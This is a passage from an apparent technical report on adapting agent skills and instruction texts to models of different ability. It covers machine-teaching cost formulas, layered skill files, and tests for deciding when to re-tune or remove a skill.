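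One kind of learner estimates the average of some quantity. The learners start with different guesses, the lowest being μ_L and the highest μ_U, and update them with each example by Bayes' rule. Let ε be the largest squared error the teacher will accept, σ² the variance of the quantity, and σ₀² the variance of each learner's starting belief, which is small if the learner is stubborn. Unless every learner already starts close enough to the truth, the number of examples is

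*n* = the larger of 1 and [(μ_U − μ_L) / (2√ε) − 1] × σ² / σ₀², rounded up.

Suppose σ² equals σ₀² and the largest acceptable error is 0.1 (so ε is 0.01). If the learners' starting guesses are up to 2 apart, the teacher needs 9 examples, however many learners there are. If the guesses are up to 4 apart, the teacher needs 19.

Splitting the learners into groups can reduce the work. If their guesses fill the whole range from μ_L to μ_U, the teacher can form five groups of similar learners and teach each with a single example. Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, give a way to compare such arrangements:

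cost = *T* + λ*S*

Here *T* is the total number of examples the teacher needs for all the groups, *S* is the average number each learner needs, and λ is the weight given to the learners' time. With 1,000 learners and λ set to 1, the weighted sum is 9 + 9 = 18 for teaching everyone together, 5 + 1 = 6 for five groups, and 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 for individual lessons.

The groups have to contain similar learners. In a simulation with 1,000 learners of the other kind, Zhu and colleagues needed 45 examples for the whole class and 12 with the best grouping. With random grouping, each group needed about as many examples as the whole class.

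These results assume that the teacher knows exactly how every learner learns. Someone tuning a text usually doesn't, and has to try out material and observe the result, treating the reader as what *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) calls a black box. The learners in the proofs can also all succeed with one well-chosen example, whereas some models can't do a task however well the text explains it. And more text can't reconcile readers that need opposite advice, such as Yu and colleagues' two models in the simulated shop, although more examples always bring the learners in the proofs closer together. The formula therefore can't be used to set the length of a shared text. Still, it gives some reason to write a few versions for groups of readers that fail in similar ways, instead of one version for everyone or one for each model.

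### Text with optional layers of detail

Agent skills already come in layers. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the agent always sees each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens. The agent reads the main instructions if the description matches the task, and opens further files only when the instructions point to them and the task needs them. Unopened files use no tokens, so a writer could keep the main instructions short for strong readers and put detailed steps in a separate file for weak ones.

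The weak reader then has to open that file, and a model that doesn't notice it is missing a step has little reason to look the step up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, tested a simpler ability, choosing the right skill from a list of descriptions. They hid a code in each skill, so a model could return the right code only by opening the right skill. These are success rates in per cent:

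| Model | 5 skills | 20 skills | 50 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 38 | 64 | 79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 96 | 72 | 100 |

The smallest model did about as well as the largest, so size was a poor guide to which models would open the right skill. The uneven results may be partly due to the small test, which had 24 tasks based on five skills. Opening skills on demand usually worked better than loading them all at once. With 50 skills loaded, the models succeeded only 13 to 40% of the time, and 100 skills didn't fit in the context.

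More layers can make the right passage harder to find. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about a book, giving them the plain text, an index of its sections, or an index with a second level of routing. In one agent program, gpt-5.4-mini got 91% of multiple-choice questions right with the single index and 64% with the extra level. In another program, the same model did equally well with all three arrangements, because it searched the plain text for names from the question. An index mattered more when the agent had 20 books to search, where the second program scored 0.46 on open questions with an index and 0.26 without. Whether a reader finds the right layer therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

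Neither study tested whether weak readers open extra explanations more often than strong ones do. A simple check is to run the weak reader twice, once with the detailed file optional and once with it already loaded. If the score is clearly higher with the file loaded, the reader isn't opening it when it should. The software can then load the file automatically whenever it runs that model. Belikova and colleagues propose something similar, a shared skill with a short added introduction for each model, role or task, but they haven't tested it.

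### When to tune again

A text can become useless or harmful as its reader improves. In *SkillDuet*, Ji, Dong and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of skills from Qwen3-4B's early attempts at simulated household tasks, then left them unchanged while they trained the model on those tasks. The skills raised its success rate by an average of 27.0 points over the first 50 training steps and 9.6 over the next 50, but lowered it by 2.0 over the last 50.

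Some of this decline was inevitable, because a model that already succeeds at most tasks has little left to gain. The model also trained only on attempts without the skills, so it may have learned to work without them. A text might lose its value more slowly when a newer model replaces the old one. *SkillForge* (2026) also found skills that helped a model at first but interfered with it as training went on. The most common cause was "procedural rigidity", which presumably means the skill held the model to a fixed procedure after the model had learned a better one.

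When a stronger model takes over, it is therefore worth testing it both with the old text and with no text:

- If the model does well without the text and the text adds little, remove the text for that model.
- If the text still helps, keep it for now and consider tuning again.
- If the text lowers the score, stop using it. Tune again if the model still fails at many tasks without it.
- If the model fails either way, the text isn't providing what it needs, so repair the text or tune again.

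The transfer gain is close to zero in both the first case and the last, so looking only at the gain would confuse them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in *Beyond Gain*, using a library of 1,251 skills. One published rule removes a skill when the gain is within 10 points of zero. For Qwen3.6-27B, this rule removed 45% of the skills for tasks the model couldn't do with or without help. The paper's own rule, which removes a skill when the model scores at least 80% without it, removed 14% of them.

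A high score without the text may only mean that the test was easy. Wang and colleagues therefore trusted a high score only if the skill helped some other model on the same task, and nearly half of the high scores failed this check. Their decisions about a skill varied between test tasks, so one task isn't enough to make the decision. The decisions also varied between models, so a library should keep a skill for the models that still need it.

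Tuning again makes financial sense if the text will get enough use. The break-even number of uses is

cost of tuning / (target regret × value of one extra success).

If tuning costs $30, the regret is 3 percentage points and each extra success is worth 5 cents, tuning breaks even after 30 / (0.03 × 0.05) = 20,000 uses. The regret is unknown until the new text exists, but results from earlier tuning on similar tasks can give a rough estimate.

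The average can also hide tasks on which the new model does worse. Xu and Wu report that in their earlier tests of commercial models, some upgrades raised the overall score but reliably lowered success on particular items. Comparing the old and new models task by task would show where the text needs to change.
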